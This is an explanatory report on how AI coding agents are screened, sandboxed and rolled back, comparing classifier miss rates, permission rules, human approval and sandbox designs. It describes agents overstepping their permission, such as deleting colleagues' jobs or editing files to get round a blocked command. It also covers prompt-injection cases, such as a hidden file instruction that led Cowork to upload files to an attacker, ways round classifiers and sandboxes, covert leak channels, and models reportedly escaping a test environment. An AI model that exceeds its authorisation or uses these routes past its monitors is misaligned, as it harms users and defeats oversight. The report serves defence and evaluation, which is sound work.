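The highest level on Anthropic's scale for grading harm in Claude Code sessions was irreversible damage to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. An agent could in principle contribute to much worse harm. It might release knowledge that helps people build a weapon, let thieves copy a powerful AI model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or cause deaths by interfering with medical or industrial equipment.

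Rollback can't reverse any of these harms. Restoring a server doesn't make readers forget what they have learned, remove stolen weights from a thief's computer or bring back the dead. A fast response may prevent further harm, for example by closing the route used to steal the weights, but it doesn't affect the copy already taken. Protection therefore has to work beforehand, through screening, staging or a boundary already in place.

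If agents made 100 independent attempts at a catastrophic action, a screen alone would need a miss rate of about 0.01% to keep the chance of any attempt succeeding to 1%. That is roughly 1,700 times lower than auto mode's 17% miss rate for overeager actions. If a boundary independently stopped 99% of the actions the screen missed, the screen's miss rate could be about 1%. In practice, the screen and the boundary may fail on the same actions, and there have been too few catastrophes to estimate the rates.

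Staging gives reviewers time and shows them the actual effects, but their decision must still be correct, because the effects can't be undone after release. A boundary can remove the need for that judgement if the agent's work doesn't require the dangerous access. For instance, an agent that maintains a laboratory's website needs no connection to the laboratory's equipment.

The most restrictive option is not to deploy the model. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the potential damage too great. It expected to release models of similar ability more widely as safeguards improved and defenders strengthened critical systems.

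### The threats compared

The table assumes that snapshots work and are beyond the agent's reach.

| Threat | What a screen could notice | What a boundary would stop | What rollback would restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A wrong target, if the screen knows what the target is | Access to systems the task doesn't need | Most local damage |
| Overeager action | A step beyond what the user authorised | Steps outside the permitted area, but not inside it | Changed or deleted files, but not the secrecy of files read |
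| Careless user | A dangerous request, unless the user has switched off the screen | Damage outside limits that the user can't casually remove | Local damage, if snapshots are automatic |
| Deceived user | Little, if it relies on the user's intent; a forbidden transfer, if it applies fixed rules | Access to secrets and unapproved destinations | Local changes, but not disclosed secrets |
| Malicious user | Suspicious requests, unless the user disguises them | Access that the provider, employer or target controls | The victim's systems, if the victim has backups, but not stolen data |
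| Prompt injection | Suspicious text, or an action unrelated to the request | Access to secrets and unapproved destinations | Altered files, if the snapshot predates the injected text |
| Harmful code in the workspace | Little from the command; more from its observed effects | Access to files and addresses outside the sandbox | Local files, but not stolen data |
| Agent with harmful aims | Openly harmful actions, but perhaps not disguised ones | Actions outside limits that the agent can't change | Local damage that someone notices |
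| Harm built from small steps | A pattern across the run, if it keeps track of earlier steps | Totals above a fixed limit, and access outside the sandbox | Local state from before the first harmful step |
| Catastrophic harm from any cause | A recognisable attempt, before it succeeds | The necessary access, if someone removed it in advance | Nothing that matters |

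## Screening actions before they run

A screen can only catch harm that is visible in the information it receives. Fixed rules check the text of a command, and privilege policies check the tool's name and the details of the call. A person who approves actions sees what the harness displays. A model classifier receives part of the session and compares the action with the user's request. Many products combine several of these screens.

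### Fixed rules on command text

In Claude Code, a rule names a tool and, optionally, a text pattern, where an asterisk matches anything. For example, `Bash(git push *)` covers shell commands that begin with "git push". According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, and uses the first one that matches. An allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a deny rule. If the shop's owner denies all of the mail program's commands, a rule that allows listing unsent mail has no effect.

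The harness splits a chain of commands into its parts and requires permission for each. It still matches the text of a command rather than what the command does, and there is usually more than one way to start a program. A deny rule covers the form the agent normally writes, and Anthropic warns that it "isn't a security boundary around the program". But rules are predictable, because the same text always gets the same result regardless of any justification the model gives.

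People also write rules that are far too broad. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Rules that allow any command accounted for 5%, and rules that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same, accounted for another 43%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Under that rule, the agent would run the shop's clean-up script without asking anyone.

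### Privilege policies on tool calls

A privilege policy lists the tools an agent may call for a task. A detailed policy also lists the permitted arguments, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. Policies work better for agents with narrow tools, such as separate tools for refunds and emails, than for an agent with a shell, where the only argument is the command text.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why the arguments of a tool call matter. In a banking task from the benchmark AgentDojo, the user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The correct call changes standing order 7 to 1,200. An attacker has planted text in the notice to make the agent call the same tool and redirect standing order 6 to the attacker's account. A policy that lists only tool names can't block the second call without also blocking the first.

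The researchers measured how much unneeded access five screens left open. For each of 97 harmless tasks, they generated calls that the task didn't need and put them to the screen, whether or not an agent would ever have proposed them. They weighted each call by its potential harm, from 1 for a reversible action affecting only the user to 27 for an irreversible one involving money or other people:

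leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls offered

Allowing one payment to a stranger counts as much as allowing 27 pointless balance checks. A list of permitted tool names scored 0.36, and four research systems scored between 0.08 and 0.13. Claude Code's auto mode scored 0.30.

A strict policy can keep an agent from completing useful tasks. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policies, the research system AC4A had a low leakage score of 0.11 but cut the share of tasks completed by 35 percentage points. Another system, Progent, scored 0.10 without reducing task completion. Auto mode reduced it by 3.4 points. So a system can be fairly strict without blocking useful work, but a low leakage score doesn't guarantee this.

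Auto mode's score is not a miss rate, because its classifier screens for danger and many of the unneeded calls were harmless. The researchers also had to instruct the agent to propose each test call, and could score auto mode only on the calls the agent made. Still, auto mode would have allowed every call needed for 74 of 581 planted attacks, compared with 25 of 609 for the strictest research system in its standard set-up. Those attacks would then have succeeded only if the agent fell for them.

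### Human approval

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, so users could approve this often without being careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything out of habit, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a permission prompt does.

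Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

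The gap is too large to dismiss, but the set-up probably widened it. The testers had no projects of their own at risk. The commands were also blatant, which helps a classifier more than a tired person, whereas an overeager agent's actions usually look like sensible problem-solving. The published results don't give the share of harmless commands that the classifier or the testers blocked, and a screen can catch almost every harmful command if it also blocks many harmless ones.

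Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If they follow that advice, the manual sessions contain riskier work.

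People did better in an experiment with short sessions and plain descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action and blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. A second group reviewed only the actions that a model referred to them and blocked 54% of the unrequested ones. The model had referred all seven, so a person had allowed each one that the second group failed to block.

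The remaining participants wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only 40% of the excess actions. They had deferred the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions when prompted. Assignment wasn't fully random, because later recruits all went into this group, so the study doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. Some of the seven actions were also ones a user might welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved. Still, an "ask" rule adds no protection beyond the judgment of the person who answers the prompt.

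### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, a classifier screens the agent's actions instead of a person. Interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in this mode. When a session enters it, the harness sets aside any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for "python", but keeps narrow rules, such as one for a particular test command.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, the harness first applies the user's remaining rules to each action. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder without review, with exceptions such as edits to Claude Code's own settings. The agent can so read the shop's code and rewrite the order page without waiting. Anthropic reasons that review shouldn't delay routine coding and that people can check the edits later through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier,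 including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and tasks the agent hands to another agent.

The classifier is a Claude model, Sonnet 5 by default. Its instructions list actions to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, live deployments and sending sensitive data to outsiders. They also list exceptions and describe the places the user trusts. At first, the trusted places are only the project folder and the online repositories already connected to it.

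The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Anthropic removes the tool results, and also removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The harness has since begun to add a few facts. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

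The classifier works in two stages:

1. A fast stage gives a one-word answer, block or allow, with instructions to lean towards blocking. Anything it allows runs immediately.
2. If the fast stage says block, the same model considers the same material again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.

The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the fast stage blocked, so it can reverse a block but can't add one. It therefore reduces false blocks and increases misses. In Anthropic's tests, the false-block rate fell from 8.5% to 0.4%, and the miss rate on real overeager actions rose from 6.6% to 17%.

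A user can clear many blocks by giving permission, but the message must name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite a shared branch of the code, because it doesn't name the branch. Permission normally covers one action. The classifier also treats a prohibition such as "don't push" as a reason to block, but the prohibition exists only in the conversation, and the harness may drop it when it shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any prohibition that must hold.

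After a block, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule that applied, and continues working. Anthropic instructs it to look for a safer method rather than a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user. In March, Anthropic wrote that the harness ended a run at this limit if there was no user to ask. According to the current documentation, the agent instead keeps working, but the blocked action still doesn't run.

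OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, called Auto-review, judges fewer actions because it reviews only those that would reach outside the sandbox. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues counted 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented examples of overeager actions. However, it cannot catch harm inside the sandbox, and OpenAI found ways to mislead it in adversarial tests.

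### What the error rates mean in use

Anthropic measured the 0.4% false-block rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses among only 52 actions, all from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders.

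Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, most blocked actions are harmless, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones. Suppose that agents attempt 100,000 actions and 100 are harmful. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier blocks 83 of the harmful actions and 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 400. Only about one in six of the roughly 483 blocks is correct.

The share of correct blocks depends heavily on how common harmful actions are:

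| Harmful actions per 100,000 | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 8 | about 2 | about 400 | 2% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | about 400 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | about 396 | 68% |

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the first column, so an operator can't tell which row applies. In the middle row, five out of six blocks are mistakes, and an owner who checks each one may start to override them as routinely as people click through prompts. This is a good reason to send the refusal back to the agent instead of to a person, since the agent can usually deal with a mistaken block by trying once more, without interrupting the user.

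The same numbers show why the fast stage is followed by a reasoning stage. The fast stage alone would block about 93 of the 100 harmful actions, but it would also block almost 8,500 harmless ones, so only about one block in 92 would be correct. The reasoning stage removes some 8,100 of those false blocks but lets about ten more harmful actions through. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm those ten actions do. It would be worthwhile if they deleted scratch files, but not if they leaked customer lists.

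### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions. They tested it on AmPermBench, their set of 128 requests that leave the limits of the user's permission unclear. The agent has to delete old branches of code, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, restart services or clear stored files. Some requests name a single job exactly, while others give only a range of ticket numbers that also matches colleagues' jobs, or hint that some old jobs "could use attention". For each request, a fixed policy determines which targets the user was entitled to change.

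The researchers ran the requests in auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the agent attempted 253 changes. A Claude Opus model labelled each change safe or unsafe by comparing it with the policy, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 unsafe changes and 22 of the 111 safe ones. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely, barely more than the 29.7% without any screen.

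Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from actions the classifier never received. Of the 253 changes, 93 were edits to files in the project folder, which skip review, and 51 of those were unsafe. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them. In the test environment, that file stands in for the storage. With a real cloud service, editing a local list would normally delete nothing, so some of these misses are probably a product of the simulation. But projects can contain files that control live systems, and edits to those would also skip review.

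Leaving out the edits reduces the miss rate only to 70%, or 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that the classifier reviewed. The rest of the gap must come mainly from differences in the actions tested. Anthropic's 52 actions were accidents in ordinary work that somebody had recognised as going too far. AmPermBench deliberately puts forbidden targets next to permitted ones and often omits the rule that separates them. Ji and colleagues say that their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's and doesn't contradict it.

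A retest in November 2026 supports this explanation. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests through newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They counted only actions that reached the classifier, so their results should be compared with the 70% rather than the 81%. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 actions outside the user's permission (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). None of the three blocked such actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

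These percentages don't rank the products, because each classifier judged its own agent's actions. They also vary between runs. When the researchers resubmitted Claude Code's 24 actions, the classifier missed 10 in one repeat and 16 in another. The number of forbidden actions an agent attempts may matter more to a user than the miss rate, and Claude Code's agent attempted the fewest.

Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that they meant only their own. No classifier can reliably enforce a rule it hasn't been given. Stronger models didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, a stronger model cut the misses to one in 24, but only because the model refused to answer at the reasoning stage, which the harness treats as a block. In a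 separate set of tasks, the number of permitted actions Claude Code blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and project the agent could touch. On the same actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks also fell. When the agents restarted the tasks with that sentence included, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. These results are a best case, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key and real users forget details. They still suggest that the shop's owner would gain more from writing "only cancel unpaid orders, and leave pre-orders alone" than from choosing a better classifier.

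Claude Code's measured miss rates vary more with the test than with anything else:

| Harmful actions tested | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to send data to outsiders (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Blatantly dangerous commands in the tester experiment (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, November retest (Yang and colleagues) | 24 | 54% |
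| Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only (Ji and colleagues) | 91 | 70% |
| Ambiguous requests, including unreviewed file edits (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% |

The classifier also changed between tests. Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack it with artificial examples. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. An operator who wants a single number should use the row closest to the agent's work. For an agent that tidies up shared systems on vague instructions, 17% is much too optimistic.

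### When the command doesn't show the harm

Clear permission doesn't help if the screen can't determine what a command will do. The build command from Wu and colleagues is harmless in one project and destructive in another. A screen that receives the same text in both cases will block safe and dangerous uses at the same rate. To catch 90% of the dangerous ones, it must also block 90% of the safe ones, however capable the model behind it.

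TS-Guard, one of the screens tested, blocked dangerous commands no more often than their safe twins (8.8% of each). Giving a screen more to read reduced harm but increased the share of safe commands it blocked. When one classifier read only the command, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 52.0% of the safe twins. When it read the whole conversation, harm fell to 17.6%, but it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. In another variant, the model also read the files that the command referred to and predicted what would happen. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the model was still unsure enough to block 61.8% of the safe twins.

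In one of the tasks, the user asked the agent to update a database with the command `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode, running on another company's models, allowed the command, which was reasonable because the user had requested exactly that command.

Auto mode partly addresses this. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's text is in an earlier tool call, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge that text, not just the command that starts the script. But the shop's clean-up script existed before the session began. Even if the agent reads it before running it and finds the lines that send the emails, those lines are in a tool result, which the classifier doesn't receive. To find the 412 emails, the classifier would need a report of what the script does when it runs, which requires running it somewhere its effects can be held back.

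## Setting the limits of a sandbox

A sandbox can limit the clean-up script without anyone working out what the script does. But someone has to decide beforehand which files the agent can read, which it can change, which network addresses it can reach, which credentials it gets, and who can make exceptions.

In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) distinguishes two purposes of these limits: protecting the user's computer from the agent, and stopping the agent from sending out data it is allowed to read or from attacking other people's computers. File limits mostly serve the first purpose and network limits the second, but they depend on each other. Anthropic warns that without network limits an agent could send out any secret it can read, and that without file limits it could alter the system to gain network access.

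Many agents run without a sandbox. Of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, three leave the sandbox off by default, two turn it on but offer to rerun failed commands outside it, and one has no sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users ran a sandbox. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional and university circles, so the figure is only a rough guide.

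### Files

Once a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, shell commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. By default they can still read almost everything on the computer, including files that contain passwords. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of secret files to hide, so the user has to name them.

In a container or virtual machine, the agent sees only the folders that the operator makes available, so the main risk is that one of them contains a secret. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files to remove before sharing a folder, such as settings files with database passwords, cloud login files and private keys. Making the folder read-only doesn't protect these files, since reading a password is enough to steal it.

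An agent needs write permission to edit code, and that permission also lets it ruin the code. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, offers a setting that allows reading and writing but not deletion. This suits a folder of documents that nobody else has copies of, but the agent can still destroy a document by overwriting it.

Some files need protection even inside a writable folder, because the harness loads its settings from them. An agent that could edit them might grant itself permissions or add a program that the harness later starts outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to these files. Codex makes its settings folder and the project's Git history folder read-only, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code.

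Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, under permission rules, so the file-reading tool may still be able to open a password file that the user has hidden from shell commands. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program that Anthropic publishes.

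### Network destinations and credentials

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each destination against an approved list, which starts empty. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't check what a command is sending. Anthropic warns that malicious code may be able to get past a check on names alone, and that approving a broad site such as GitHub can let data out.

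OpenAI lets its own staff's agents connect to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The agents' web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages. According to OpenAI's documentation, the cloud version of Codex can use the network to install software during a set-up phase before the agent starts. The shop's owner could likewise install the packages the agent needs, then close the network route before starting the agent.

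The order database is harder to reach from inside Claude Code's sandbox, because most database programs ignore the proxy settings and so can't connect even to an approved address. The owner could exempt the database command from the sandbox, but the command would then have the owner's full access to the computer. It would be safer to build a small tool that runs outside the sandbox, connects to the database itself, and accepts only a few kinds of request, such as looking up an order.

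Such a tool also keeps the database password away from the agent. A proxy can do the same for the keys to web services. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives each agent job its own virtual machine, which holds a placeholder instead of each real key. When the agent sends a request to the exact host the key is for, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key. If the service repeats the key in its response, the proxy removes it.

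Claude Code has a similar option, which works only if the user also lets the proxy decrypt traffic. Otherwise, the service receives the placeholder and rejects the login, so the task fails but the key isn't exposed. It is worse to forget to specify which hosts a key is for, because the proxy will then supply the real key to any approved destination.

Some credential usually has to be inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a setup in which the agent's code can read one key, but that key can only connect the environment to OpenAI's service. Credentials kept outside the sandbox also need narrow permissions, because a proxy that stops the agent from stealing a key will still add that key to harmful requests.

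### Who can make exceptions

When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may request to rerun it outside. Depending on the mode, the user or the auto mode classifier approves or rejects the request. However, if an existing allow rule matches the command, it also approves the rerun, without a prompt. A user who allowed every "python" command to avoid interruptions may not realise that the rule can also let Python programs run outside the sandbox.

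Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing. Users can turn off both behaviours, but sandboxes can block legitimate work, which is a reason to leave reruns on. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox either blocked too much for the task or left too much open. But repeated offers to rerun commands also lead users to disable the sandbox altogether. When a tool needs one more folder or address, it is better to allow access to it and keep the command in the sandbox.

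Neither the agent nor the project it works on should be able to loosen the sandbox's limits. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let files in a downloaded project make Claude Code run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for that agreement before it processes the project's settings. Companies can also set the limits themselves instead of leaving them to individual users. OpenAI, for example, requires its staff to run Codex in a sandbox, through settings they can't override.

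### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

All of these limits depend on whatever enforces them. In an operating-system sandbox, that is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open a file or use the network. A container gives a program its own view of the files, network and other running programs, but shares the machine's kernel with other programs. *Tracekit Box* notes that a flaw in that kernel is a flaw in every container on the machine. A virtual machine simulates a separate computer with its own kernel.

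| Boundary | What enforces it | What hostile code would have to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The computer's own kernel | The shared kernel, unless the rules have a gap |
| Hardened container | The computer's own kernel, with most privileges removed | The shared kernel, unless the set-up has a mistake |
| Container with gVisor | A substitute that handles most requests to the kernel | gVisor first, and then the real kernel |
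| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, the software that runs the simulated computer | The hypervisor or its simulated devices |

To harden a container, the operator removes its administrative privileges, makes its system files read-only, disconnects it from outside networks and caps its memory and number of processes. Anthropic says a container's strength depends on this set-up, and rates gVisor and virtual machines as excellent when correctly configured. It cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor. Firecracker, a hypervisor that Amazon uses to run its customers' code, leaves out most simulated devices so that there is less to attack.

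The type of boundary makes little difference for mistakes and overeager actions. An agent that confuses the live database with a test copy can delete the orders from inside the strongest virtual machine, without attacking the kernel, if it has the password and a route to the database. The type matters more when the agent runs malicious code or when a capable model looks for a way around its limits. It can be hard to tell how well a product would withstand either because, as Willison complains, companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly.

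### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary in each of three products. When someone asks the chat service claude.ai to run code, the code runs on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container whose files last only for that session. The code can't reach the user's computer, which limits the harm to the user but also prevents the agent from working on the user's own files. The risk falls on Anthropic and its other customers, whose sessions run on the same infrastructure, so most of the security work before launch went into conventional matters such as network settings and logins between internal services.

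Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine because it would be of limited use without access to the developer's files and tools. When the operating-system sandbox is on, it blocks changes outside the project folder and unapproved network connections. The project folder and any readable secrets remain exposed, and a process outside the sandbox can let a command escape. The design therefore depends on someone judging exceptions well, which Anthropic considers reasonable only because most users are developers who can read shell commands.

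Cowork's users mostly can't, so Anthropic put the agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine contains the folder the user selects and a Claude settings folder, while the user's credentials stay outside. In the first version, the agent's whole loop ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic then moved the loop outside so that the agent could at least respond and help fix the fault. The code that the agent runs still executes in the virtual machine.

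Anthropic says this made little difference to security, which is plausible for code that still runs in the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved local tool servers, the programs that connect the agent to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine. The sandbox doesn't limit these servers, so a user or administrator has to decide which ones to trust.

Cowork's virtual machine also hides what happens inside it from the monitoring software that many companies use to detect suspicious activity on employees' computers. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring. Logs from the harness are useful even when monitoring software can see the agent. OpenAI uses the software's alerts to learn that Codex did something unusual, then checks Codex's logs for the user's request, the approvals and the tool results that might explain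 it.

### A leak through a permitted service

A third party found a way to get data out of Cowork without breaking the virtual machine. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to function, so that address was on the approved list. Hidden instructions in a malicious file in the user's folder led the agent to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on the same service. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

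Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything that anyone can do there, including storing files in a stranger's account. To fix this, it added a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry that session's own token. Anthropic's servers couldn't easily make this check, because requests from Cowork arrive looking like those from any other customer.

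Anthropic also argues that model-based defences could not have caught the leak, because nothing looked unusual. That seems too strong, since the user hadn't asked for the upload and a screen that compares actions with requests might have flagged it. But such a screen might also have missed the upload, whereas the repaired proxy always rejects the attacker's key.

Anthropic drew the broader lesson that it should distrust the parts it had built itself. The hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel's built-in filter had all held, while Anthropic's custom proxy had failed. Skilled attackers had been testing the standard parts since long before AI agents existed, so other people had already found and fixed many flaws in them, but few people had ever attacked the new proxy.

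This is a sensible reason to use established software, but the evidence is a handful of incidents at one company. The proxy also had more ways to fail than a part that blocks everything, because it had to let some traffic through. Established software can also fail where traffic is let through. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that its models had escaped a test environment through an unknown flaw in the one service they could reach, a third-party product, and had then broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The software at any opening in a sandbox therefore deserves the most scrutiny, even if it is established.

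### The confinement problem

The difficulty is much older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that the customer can see from wrong results that a program does its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

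Lampson divided the possible leaks into three groups:

- Storage channels are places where the program can leave data for another program to read, such as a file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program has to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for its services, which could have data encoded in it.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information. A program can vary how hard it works the computer, for instance, and another program can read the pattern from the machine's performance.

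Forbidding the confined program from calling any other program would stop all of them. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical", because it would also have to forbid ordinary requests to the operating system, which can carry information. The shop's agent couldn't look up an order under such a rule. A looser version lets the program call others that are either trusted or also confined, but it is hard to decide which to trust. Cowork's designers had good reason to trust Anthropic's own service, but that service would store files for any customer, including an attacker.

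Lampson proposed that the customer should determine everything that goes into legitimate and covert channels. Anthropic's repair does a little of this, since the agent can no longer choose whose account receives the data, though it can still choose what to send. Where full control is too burdensome, Lampson suggested instead limiting how much information can get out.

Suppose the shop's agent may send customers 20 emails a day, each up to 2,000 characters long. An attacker who had placed an order could receive some of these emails. The limits allow 40,000 characters a day in total, enough for the names and addresses of about 400 customers at 100 characters each. If a tool instead fills in a fixed template and the agent chooses only the order number, the agent has almost no room to hide data in an email, but it can no longer answer unusual questions.

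### The shop's boundary

The shop's owner may not be able to judge shell commands, so a boundary with no exceptions during a session makes more sense than one that keeps asking. These limits would suit the work described so far:

| Choice | Limit | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Place to run | A virtual machine or hardened container with a copy of the shop's code | Anything it likes to that copy |
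| Readable files | The code, with password files removed | Find a secret that the owner overlooked |
| Writable files | The code, but not the harness's settings or any backups | Break or delete the code |
| Network | Only the model provider's service, and only with the shop's own account | Send the provider whatever it reads |
| Order database | A tool outside the sandbox that can look up and delete orders | Delete the wrong orders |
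| Email | A tool outside the sandbox that fills in templates and writes only to the customer on the order, at most 20 times a day | Send a customer the wrong template |
| Exceptions | No reruns outside and no work without the sandbox; only the owner can change the limits, between sessions | Ask for a change and wait |

The clean-up script opens its own connections to the database and the mail server, so inside this boundary it would fail before deleting any orders or sending any emails. The agent could still delete the same 412 orders through the database tool, including the 30 paid pre-orders. The owner could cap deletions at a few a day, but the agent's job includes removing stale orders, and any cap loose enough for that job would also allow some mistaken deletions. So the owner needs a way to restore deleted orders.

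## Restoring state with snapshots and rollback

The simplest way to make deleted orders recoverable is to copy the whole order table before the agent starts. But an agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, and copying everything before each one would be slow and soon fill the disk. Rollback systems therefore save only what changes.

### Snapshots, journals and process checkpoints

A copy-on-write snapshot initially records which data existed at a given moment without copying it. When a program later changes some of that data, the system writes the new version elsewhere and keeps the old one. If the shop's files total 2 gigabytes and the agent changes 3 megabytes of them, the snapshot takes up roughly 3 megabytes. The unchanged data exists only once, so a snapshot doesn't protect against a failed disk.

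A journal lists changes in the order they happened. *Data Integrity*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, recommends logging every change made since the last backup, because the backup doesn't contain them. Suppose the shop takes six orders an hour, backs up at midnight, and loses the order table at 6 p.m. The backup lacks that day's 108 orders, but with a journal the owner can restore the backup and replay the day's changes up to just before the deletion.

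Running programs also hold data in memory. A process checkpoint saves that memory and the point the program has reached, so the program can continue from there. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines copy-on-write file snapshots with process checkpoints that record only the memory changed since the last checkpoint.

Remote services rarely offer snapshots, so Planarian prepares a compensating action for each supported change as the agent makes it. Its database connector, for example, saves a row's old values in the same transaction that changes the row. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the database changes in place. In their system and database administration tasks, managing both local and remote state added 1–3% to completion time.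 Planarian covers only services that have a suitable connector.

Most products restore much less. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, sort them by what a checkpoint contains:

| Type of checkpoint | What it restores | What it leaves out | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The conversation, task progress and pending steps | Files and running programs | LangGraph, CrewAI |
| Workspace | Project files, and in some products the conversation | Running programs and files outside the project | Cline, Hermes |
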